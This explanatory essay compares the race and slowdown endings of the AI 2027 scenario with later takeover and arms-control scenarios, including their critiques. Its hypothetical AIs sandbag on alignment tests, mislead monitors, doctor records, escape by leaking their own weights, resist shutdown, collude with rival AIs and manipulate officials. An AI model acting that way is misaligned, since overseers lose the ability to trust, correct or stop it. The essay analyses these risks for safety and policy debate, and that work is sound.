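*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using its newest model, Agent-4. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops using it, and humans keep control of the future, but only a small group of them holds that control.

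### The case against Agent-4

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits their work, so OpenBrain's algorithmic research overall is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, or roughly a year of progress every week. At this speed, a two-month lead over DeepCent equals about eight years of ordinary algorithmic research.

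Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a few areas where answers were easy to check, OpenBrain couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest during training. Agent-4 developed strong drives to complete tasks and advance AI research, and it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a chief executive might treat annoying regulations. OpenBrain wants Agent-4 to design the next model, Agent-5, so instead of trying to escape, Agent-4 plans to give Agent-5 goals that serve Agent-4.

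The safety team sees only hints of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs them. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work doesn't call for it, but the probes also give false alarms. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models to study, and found that its methods can't reliably detect or remove their misalignment. So the team can't show that Agent-4 is hiding something, though it could be.

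AI 2027 says it is very plausible that OpenBrain wouldn't have caught such a system at all, so both endings start with some good luck.

OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 while it investigates, and to have the older Agent-3 help design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. Stopping would disrupt the company, which already depends on Agent-4 for much of its daily work, including cybersecurity, partly because it is so afraid of Chinese hackers. The company's leaders listen, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they keep using Agent-4.

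### The leak and the committee

In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage the backlash. Congress issues subpoenas. America's allies discover that the United States has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, Russia, India and Israel join the demand.

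The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. For the first time, the government helps manage the company. The government also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after employees protest. It tightens control because it is worried about misalignment, the power of a private company, and ordinary problems such as lost jobs. None of these worries is specifically about China, although fear of China drove most of the earlier growth in state involvement.

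The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that OpenBrain runs a serious risk of an AI takeover if it keeps trusting that system. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would sacrifice the lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with missile strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to work.

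Committee members could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to pause. Suppose they all think that continuing brings a 20% chance of takeover, and that pausing would make a Chinese victory 50 percentage points more likely. If a member considers a Chinese victory 30% as bad as a takeover, the expected harm from pausing is 15% of the harm of a takeover, which is less than the 20% from continuing, so it is better to pause. For a member who considers it half as bad, the expected harm from pausing rises to 25%, and it is better to continue. How bad a member considers a Chinese victory relative to a takeover corresponds to enmity in the 2013 race model. The calculation leaves out the possibility that China's AI is also misaligned, which would make a Chinese victory much worse.

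The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The summary of *AI 2027* adds that the decision-makers would lose a lot of power if they slowed their research down. Some of them might therefore have voted to continue even if DeepCent had been years behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so only two members vote differently. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the committee's own fears are enough to tip the vote, without any new evidence.

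### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the document that describes how its models should behave and lightly retrains Agent-4. This removes the warning signs but leaves the model misaligned. The 2021 framework had identified this kind of fix as the most worrying, because it works just well enough to make people confident.

OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers working on its secret models. With help from copies of Agent-3, they must monitor 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which mislead them about parts of the research. The researchers become more suspicious and write urgent memos, which the company ignores, as it did their earlier ones. By November, Agent-4 has produced Agent-5, whose overriding goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

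Agent-5 is extremely useful, and it makes sure the Oversight Committee sees reassuring evidence. It offers to run power stations, develop profitable products and help the armed forces win the arms race. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy. AI 2027 suggests that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, since many powerful people already want to believe they can trust it.

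DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. China's leader fears that the United States will soon be able to topple his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

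In October, people in AI 2027 argue that the United States can't pause because its lead is too short, but in November they argue that it shouldn't pause because its lead is long enough to win. Aschenbrenner had hoped that a larger lead would give somebody time to be careful. The extra month makes no difference in this scenario, partly because the people in charge think they have already dealt with the problem, and a lead only helps with safety if whoever holds it still believes there is something to investigate.

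Over the next few months, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It doesn't attempt an open coup, because people could probably still switch it off. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could plausibly keep control. The takeover therefore happens around the beginning of 2028, more than two years before the killing starts.

In early 2028, China's new model, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new drones and missiles, and perhaps to prepare a nuclear first strike. The commanders overcome their reluctance to take people out of military decisions and deploy Agent-5 throughout the armed forces. In Beijing,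 the Chinese systems make the same argument about American weapons. The warnings are partly self-fulfilling, since each country responds by building more weapons.

Until now, people have mostly cited the race as a reason to trust AI, but AI systems have begun using it to manipulate people as well.

Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI systems plan the factories and most regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month, about the rate at which the United States makes cars. Kokotajlo discussed this build-up in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said the motive would partly be fear that China would otherwise build a robot army and win future wars. But he also expected investors to pay for the robots even if China weren't a threat, because the robots would be so profitable. The build-up might be slower without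 a race, but it would probably still happen.

By 2029, the United States and China have enormous arsenals. They agree to stop building weapons and to replace their AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to promote the flourishing of both countries. Their existing AI systems design it together, along with the chips it runs on, and international monitors watch as each side replaces its old machines. The treaty is a sham because Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems, made to avoid a conflict between them. It ends the arms race between the two states while the AI takeover continues.

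Consensus-1 fills the economic zones with factories, then expands into the areas where people live. In mid-2030, it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

Some critics find this last step hard to believe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cleaner air and constant genetic monitoring for new viruses could make it very hard for a disease to spread unnoticed, and that a world able to build the scenario's other inventions by 2030 should be able to build these defences too. That seems right if people still control the technology, but in the race ending Consensus-1 has effectively captured the governments that would have to order the defences. Buterin's objection is a better reason to hope that people would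 survive than that they would regain control. Lifland told Filan that he considers the outcome overdetermined once misaligned systems are running everything and everybody defers to them.

### The slowdown ending

When the committee votes to slow down instead, it doesn't switch Agent-4 off immediately, because the members who want to go faster are still influential. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, so they have to message one another in English, which people and weaker AI systems can read.

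OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its alignment expertise about fivefold. This partly reverses a mistake it made in May, when it sidelined some AI safety sympathizers to protect its secrets. The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their research, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have learned a great deal about how systems like itself think, and to have hidden this so that it could shape Agent-5 for its own purposes. OpenBrain's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

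In the slowdown ending, the committee sees this evidence only because it slows down before it has proof. In the race ending, Agent-4 is just as guilty, but the evidence against it stays circumstantial because OpenBrain doesn't stop to investigate.

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English. Its developers avoid training the reasoning to look good, since that would teach the model to hide bad intentions. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is otherwise much like Agent-4's, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. It makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. Hundreds of researchers use it to test different training methods, and read its reasoning to see which goals it picked up. They might also spend 40% of their training computation on alignment, up from 1%. By January 2028, they have Safer-2, which is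 aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

OpenBrain uses up its whole lead on a single round of repairs, and by December 2027 the two countries' systems are about equally capable. Aschenbrenner had predicted that a project only two months ahead would keep racing, and this loss of the lead shows why it would.

The government gives OpenBrain more computing power to keep it from falling behind. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the most advanced projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. The Act's limits cause little trouble because the companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project. The leaders are more willing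 to accept nationalization because OpenBrain has a poor safety record and they don't want it to continue alone.

China sees that it will soon fall far behind, so it wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The technology for checking compliance is well advanced, but neither government wants to appear to give in or fully trusts the checks. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its controls on chips.

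Both sides also try to sabotage each other. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February. Sabotage helps the United States get ahead in this scenario, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped that the threat of it would hold states back.

DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. But a pause like OpenBrain's would put it further behind, so it looks for an alignment method that is quick and barely affects performance. Many experts claim to have one. DeepCent has less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August, and it picks a method that looks promising to everyone in the room but fails. China makes much the same mistake here as the United States makes in the race ending, for much the same reason.

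In February 2028, America's Safer-3 makes research 200 times as fast, against 150 times for China's DeepCent-1. The President asks Safer-3 for advice and gets three options. The United States can hold its AI back and let China overtake it, race hard enough to crush China, or make a deal that lowers the risk of war and leaves more time to be careful. The President picks the second option, which *AI 2027* labels "We win, they lose". China is already hinting at nuclear war.

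In April, OpenBrain develops Safer-4, which is far more capable than people in every field. Its safety tests look good, but AI systems wrote most of them, and some researchers beg for more time. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. It deploys Safer-4 without being sure that the model is aligned, though it turns out to be.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick. It runs some American-designed tests on its own computers and finds no problem. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests. This is a reasonable worry, but China cannot trust the Americans because they are its rivals in the race, even though they are best placed to warn it.

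DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray China. In July, it and Safer-4 agree to divide the resources of space, with Safer-4 getting the larger share because its side is stronger. They also draft a public peace treaty, which both governments accept. As in the race ending, the two systems design a successor called Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, but this time Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 still keeps the deal secret from Beijing.

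The countries replace their chips, tensions fall and the economy booms. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters bring down the Chinese government without bloodshed, and democratic elections follow. Most countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

### What changes and what doesn't

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
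| OpenBrain's lead | Grows from two months to three by November 2027 | Gone by December 2027; OpenBrain is slightly ahead again in February 2028 |
| OpenBrain's share of world AI computing power | 20% in August 2027, with no merger afterwards | Rises from 20% to 50% in November 2027 |
| State involvement | Officials help manage OpenBrain, then come to depend on Agent-5 | Officials help manage OpenBrain, and the government merges its competitors' projects into it |
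| China's attempt to get a slowdown | The President refuses in November 2027 | Talks fail in December 2027 |
| Treaty | 2029, between two misaligned AI systems | July 2028, between an aligned American system and a misaligned Chinese one |
| Who controls the AI | No human | The Oversight Committee controls America's; no human controls China's |

Racing continues in both endings. The slowdown affects one American project for a few months, during which China speeds up and the United States gathers the computing power to overtake it again. Diplomats never negotiate a treaty without superintelligent systems to design it. The state is more deeply involved in the slowdown ending, which goes better. That may be because the merger of American AI projects came after the decision to slow down and helped make up for the lost time.

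In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 does what the Oversight Committee tells it to, so there is no AI takeover. This leaves enormous power with a group of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, but they hold back for reasons that include conscience and fear that their allies or the AI systems would betray them. To stop members from using AI to plot against one another, the committee lets every member read everyone's conversations with the models. It also gives both parties equal access to AI in the 2028 election, partly because a member might otherwise alert the public.

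The AI 2027 team doesn't think this arrangement could last. People would eventually realize how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee would then have to give it up or end democracy, and the team considers both plausible. Forethought had warned of this danger in a single national project. The ending seems happy because the committee mostly behaves well. A reader who doubts that it would has reason to see the ending as little more than an escape from misaligned AI.

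### How believable is the slowdown?

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The team then returned to the committee's vote and worked out how people were most likely to stay in control from there. It thinks slowing down is the better choice but doesn't recommend the rest of the slowdown ending as a plan. In an appendix, the team describes that ending as a way to "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and good people winning power struggles, and acknowledges that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

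Lifland told Filan that the team spent some time trying to write a better ending, in which people would survive even if alignment took much longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a realistic way to get the governments to wait that long. They kept the weaker ending partly because publishing only one ending might have made them look more certain of disaster than they were.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms praises the project but argues that only the race ending is realistic. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The piece gives his own opinion, not necessarily MIRI's.

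He doubts that American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to managing people, so they would probably conclude that the AI needed closer supervision, when it needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. His doubt is reasonable when applied to the vote, since four of the ten committee members want to slow down even in the race ending, on evidence that the company's own leaders found inconclusive. But public anger could move politicians who had never thought much about alignment.

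Harms also thinks people are worse at cooperating than the ending implies. He expects that if one country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, he expects that some developers would take their models abroad and start again, and that both governments would probably cheat. The slowdown ending partly avoids this objection, because the two governments don't cooperate until AI systems have designed a treaty that is very hard to break. OpenBrain does go back to an older model, but its competitors' computing power keeps it from being overtaken. The ending therefore relies more on the cooperation of five American companies than on trust between the United States and China.

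Pausing OpenBrain alone could be a problem if the American companies were closer together. Harms considers it "very wrong" to assume that one of them would be at least three months ahead of the others. If two competitors were only weeks behind OpenBrain, they would overtake it during its pause, and the government would have to restrain all three companies at once. The government could do so by law, but the Oversight Committee has authority only over OpenBrain.

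Harms also objects to the scenario's treatment of Agent-4, which he expects would foresee the committee's vote and prepare for it, most likely by escaping beforehand. AI 2027 partly anticipates this objection. It says a misaligned system probably wouldn't try to escape, because the danger of discovery would outweigh the benefits, but it lists reasons this might be wrong. One is that a developer hurried by the race might respond with only a hasty fix, so the system could lose less by being caught. If Harms is right about escape, the vote comes too late to matter much.

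He is also uneasy about how OpenBrain gets an aligned model. It trains many models, reads their reasoning, and keeps changing the method until the results look right. Suppose five out of a hundred training methods produce an aligned model and another five produce a misaligned model that hides its misalignment well. All ten would pass, so a developer picking one of them would have only an even chance of getting an aligned model. Avoiding direct training on the reasoning should reduce the number of models that hide their goals, but choosing among models by how safe they look brings back some of the danger. The AI 2027 team's admission of optimism applies to this concern but doesn't resolve it.

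Lifland agreed with Filan's suggestion that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places, and added that the people in the slowdown ending couldn't have been very confident that things would go well. Kokotajlo had gone further in an earlier interview, calling the ending a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for, according to the summary published with Rodriguez's interview. In 2026 his team proposed about a decade of slower development instead (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Harms and the team therefore largely agree that the slowdown ending is unlikely, though Harms thinks it is even less likely than the team does.

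The blog post *LessDoom*, published the day after the scenario, argues that the main drawback of an American slowdown is a higher chance that a Chinese company wins, and objects that neither ending shows this happening. A commenter replied that slowing down might encourage China to slow down too, and that a misaligned AI would kill everyone whichever country built it.

The complaint is a little unfair, since OpenBrain does lose its entire lead and China does consider war. But AI 2027 lacks a third ending, in which the committee votes to slow down, the competing companies refuse to hand over their computing power, and DeepCent pulls ahead with its low-effort alignment method. The slowdown would then have changed which country's AI took over without preventing a takeover.

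## Later scenarios with different rivals, or with no race

Max Harms doubted *AI 2027*'s assumptions that one American company would be months ahead of the others and that Agent-4 would do nothing while a committee voted on its future. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which a researcher wrote with the AI Futures Project's help in early 2026, changes both assumptions. Other scenarios from 2025 and 2026 have no foreign rival or no coup, and in one the United States and China agree to slow down. If racing drives the events of *AI 2027*, changes like these should lead to very different endings.

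### Three American companies and an Agent-4 that fights back

In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. China's DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. The scenario keeps the 2027 dates to limit the number of changes, but it also assumes slightly easier alignment, a more competent US government and a larger role for AI persuasion. The closer race therefore can't be the only cause of the outcome.

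The race does harm at first. The companies need revenue and fear losing customers, so they release powerful agents early. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its medicines, and the model removes a safety check to make it faster. Four patients die, and the model's records show that it had identified the risk of overdoses. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress requires AI companies to submit their best models for government testing. The race has pushed companies to deploy early and so produced a warning while the models are still fairly weak, but OpenBrain, which is ahead, largely ignores it.

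The companies also take different approaches to alignment. Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable for longer than its competitors do, and ends up with an aligned model, Elara-3. When a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4, the President orders the two models to test each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its own records and throws suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. The President has it shut down, even though this risks losing the race to China. The committee in *AI 2027* had no comparable model from another company to test Agent-4 or replace it. A country loses less by giving up an untrusted model if a domestic competitor has one that is nearly as good.

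The foreign rival has the opposite effect, because it gives Agent-4 a way to escape. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so before the shutdown it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent it forms an alliance with the Chinese model, which is also misaligned and has enough influence there to hide what they are doing. China soon stops running Agent-4 as well, but by then it has copied itself to computers around the world. It publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

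The US government threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would rather have an AI of their own than depend on America's. As tensions rise, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of weapons. Meanwhile, the President has ended the domestic race by using the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which had already absorbed NeuroMorph.

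In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at nuclear war. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at 10% and expect Elara-3 to outgrow them soon, so they offer a deal. The Chinese system gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and humans keep the Earth. A public treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power until a new system can enforce the agreement.

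Whether this counts as an AI takeover is debatable. People still govern themselves, but two misaligned systems have secured three-quarters of the universe by threatening a war. The author thought it just as plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to write. The author was also surprised by how closely the ending resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Since members of the AI Futures Project helped choose the events, the resemblance is weak evidence that a closer race would end the same way.

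### Takeovers with little need for a foreign rival

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. In the scenario, the company OpenEye develops a model, U3, that takes over most of OpenEye's research and reasons in a form people can't read. Competition gives OpenEye a reason to hurry, and it keeps using U3 even though it can't verify the model's goals. U3 gains control of OpenEye's computers and spreads beyond them. It then tricks the United States and China into a war and releases biological weapons. A few people survive under its control.

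In Clymer's scenario, hostility between states makes the last stage of the takeover easier, after OpenEye has already lost control. The first half of the story would change little if China did not exist, because commercial competition is enough to explain OpenEye's haste and U3 subverts the company from inside. The second half depends more on the rivalry, which U3 uses to turn the two strongest armed forces against each other. Without it, U3 might rely on biological weapons alone, or wait until people had given it more control. Both options seem possible, though they might be riskier for U3.

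*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a scenario that depends even less on states. A company called Galvanic gives its model, Sable, enormous computing power to work on hard mathematical problems. While working on them, Sable finds a way to keep its own goals through later training. Galvanic then deploys it to customers like any new product. Copies of Sable escape the company's control, acquire money and human helpers, and cause a pandemic that leaves society more dependent on AI. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies.

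Nobody recognizes the danger in time, so no government has to choose between an untrusted model and defeat by China. Other AI developers matter more than foreign governments because one of them might build a system that could compete with Sable. Galvanic would probably have made the same mistake without a foreign rival. The story resembles the older "brain in a box" scenario in this respect, although Sable spends longer gathering resources.

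Competition between states still matters to the book's argument about prevention, because a race can be the main obstacle to preventing a takeover even if it has almost no effect on how the takeover happens. If any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, a country gains nothing by stopping alone while another continues, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban.

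### Losing control without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system plotted against them. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests.

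A government that depends on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it has to worry about strikes. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems staffed its police and army, it could ignore its citizens more safely, as some governments with oil wealth do now. Automated companies could also spread the problem by lobbying for laws that favour further automation. Citizens would still have elections, but they would have lost the economic and military importance that made governments listen to them.

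In *Gradual Disempowerment*, managers and officials make thousands of small decisions to replace people with cheaper and better AI systems, rather than one decisive choice about a doubtful model. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* describes a similar scenario, but its AI systems pursue the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each system might do exactly what the institution using it asks. The result is an AI takeover only if the systems end up making the important decisions and the goals they serve have drifted away from human interests.

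Commercial competition could drive this process within a single country, but that country's government could slow it by law, for example by requiring that humans hold certain jobs. A foreign rival makes such a law risky, because a state that kept slower human officers in its army might lose a war, and one that protected human jobs might fall behind economically. Rivalry between states matters more here than in Sable's takeover, which happens before governments understand it. This fits what the 2021 framework implied about slow takeovers.

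### A scenario in which the race stops

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario about ending the race that presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. In *AI 2040*, American leaders make unusually wise choices, while other governments pursue their own interests and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

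Kokotajlo set out the alternatives in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A president could let the companies race (Plan D), use a few months of the American lead to work on safety (Plan C), or do that while also sabotaging China (Plan B). Plan S is a worldwide shutdown. His team wrote short scenarios for the three racing plans. In each, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance, so the race continues even when China wants it to stop.

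Plan A goes roughly like this:

1. In 2029, the two governments make a deal and halt AI development for about six months while they install monitoring equipment.
2. From 2030, companies resume work in monitored data centres. They improve their models mainly by adding chips, because new algorithms are harder to control and can spread to secret projects. They also publish their research, which helps companies in other countries to catch up.
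3. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. People use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and keep them in secure data centres where AI systems from other companies watch them.
4. Around 2040, once people are convinced that they have aligned AI, they give it control over the most dangerous levers of government, such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

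Under Plan A, the stop in the mid-2030s can last longer if alignment turns out to be harder. This is the main difference from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain uses up its whole lead on a few months of repairs. Safety under Plan A doesn't depend on the size of anybody's lead, because nobody has to finish before a rival catches up.

#### Checking compliance

Inspectors would begin with the chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a licensed data centre. To find chips already in use, they would check sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power stations produce. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team expects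 this to find 98.5% of existing chips.

Each country would let the other inspect its data centres. Devices in the data centres would publish research activity almost as it happened, so that academics and rival companies could raise the alarm too. Kokotajlo pushed for this "total research transparency" because he thinks occasional government audits would be too easy to fool. He told 80,000 Hours that the first equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could start today by sending people to check that the chips are switched off, although switching them off would also cut off AI services.

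China might hide some chips in a secret project, and the AI Futures Project worked through a case in which China builds one under a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the much larger public projects could do it in months, so a world without a deal would be even more dangerous. If progress instead needs enormous numbers of chips, he argues, a small project isn't an urgent threat. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that China's covert project would both stay hidden and move fast enough.

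One reader objected that China might join the deal and cheat, since it would benefit just from slowing the United States down. That motive is plausible, but it also explains why China might sign. For Washington, it matters more whether cheating would let China overtake the United States, and the estimate of under 10% depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

#### What holds the deal together

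China's main reason to sign would be fear of permanent defeat. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders currently expect their position to improve with time, but may change their minds as the American lead in computing power starts to matter. Among the reasons for the United States to sign, he emphasizes that nobody can reliably control superintelligence yet, that a president or CEO who did control it could become a dictator, and that a race could lead to war. He guesses that the United States would be more reluctant than China because it is ahead.

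The plan also needs a way to stop a country that breaks the deal. Companies would keep accumulating chips for years, so a new race would be much faster than the one the deal interrupted. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, within reach of the rival's forces but away from either country's cities. The chips might also need regular codes from the rival to keep working. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM, the deterrence system that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Unlike in MAIM, the two countries would agree to be vulnerable, and the new data centres could still have strong protection against theft.

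Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would wrongly approve a dangerous system, especially in the first few years. He also worries that the deal could collapse, for example if a war over Taiwan made the two countries stop sharing information. His team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. He thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

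### The case against Plan A

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the growing stock of chips could make a failed deal worse than no deal. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The growth by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it would take less than a day.

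Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would prevent this. A country with nuclear weapons can expect retaliation if it attacks. But under Plan A, a country that destroyed a cheater's data centres would lose its own as well. Both countries would also lose their chip factories and most of their robots, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then these would make up most of the economy. If the United States cheated, China would have to accept certain economic disaster to prevent a catastrophe it might not believe in, and the United States could already have copied its best model elsewhere.

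Kokotajlo accepts that countries might back out of a deal, but replies that they would do so only if the danger seemed fairly small, and that they would have had several more years to study alignment. This is reassuring only if their judgement is good, and he considers mistaken regulators the most likely cause of failure. How much Davidson's objection matters depends on the danger without a deal. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse, but if the risk were 10%, making the intelligence explosion hundreds of times faster could raise it a great deal.

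Davidson would start by banning new data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, countries would need time to build more chips before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because extra chips would let developers use safer but less efficient models. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer either. He favours starting with his own because it would be easier to switch from later, which seems a good argument while so much remains uncertain.

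#### Would both sides sign?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better verification can't settle a dispute over relative power. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. By Davidson's figures, the United States could go from having about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal to less than twice as much by 2040.

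The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not think it is losing. China is perhaps eight months behind in AI, but leads in electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots. A member of the AI 2040 team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time. Fear of misalignment could make both want one, since that fear doesn't depend on who is ahead.

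The same critique points out that Plan A gives countries a way to wreck each other's economies but no procedure for resolving ordinary disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning while it works, which American regulators consider dangerous. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. The AI 2040 team member invited suggestions for a better procedure and said that even bargaining without fixed rules would improve on a race, though a government would probably want more than such bargaining before giving a rival the power to wreck its economy.

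After criticism from Richard Ngo and others, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25–50%. He argues that China would catch up only a little, because it copies or steals so much from American companies that slowing them would slow China too.

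He called this idea tentative, but if he is right, it undermines one of the main arguments for racing. In *AI 2027*, the committee assumes that DeepCent will continue at full speed if OpenBrain pauses. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries would slow down as it got closer. It might still overtake eventually, especially if it used the pause to build up its own research.

#### Delay and concentrated power

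Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, prefers ordinary trial and error to a detailed plan, except for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He also doubts the scenario's extremely fast economic growth. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI 2040 team replies that a decade of slower development would leave much more room for trial and error than a race that gives people a few months to correct their mistakes.

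The team also thinks delaying superintelligence would sacrifice little, because AI as capable as human experts could already double the economy every year and cure many diseases. If Krier is right about growth, people would wait longer for these benefits. But Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons not to delay indefinitely. Treaties tend to break down, as the New START nuclear treaty did, and better technology would gradually make secret projects easier.

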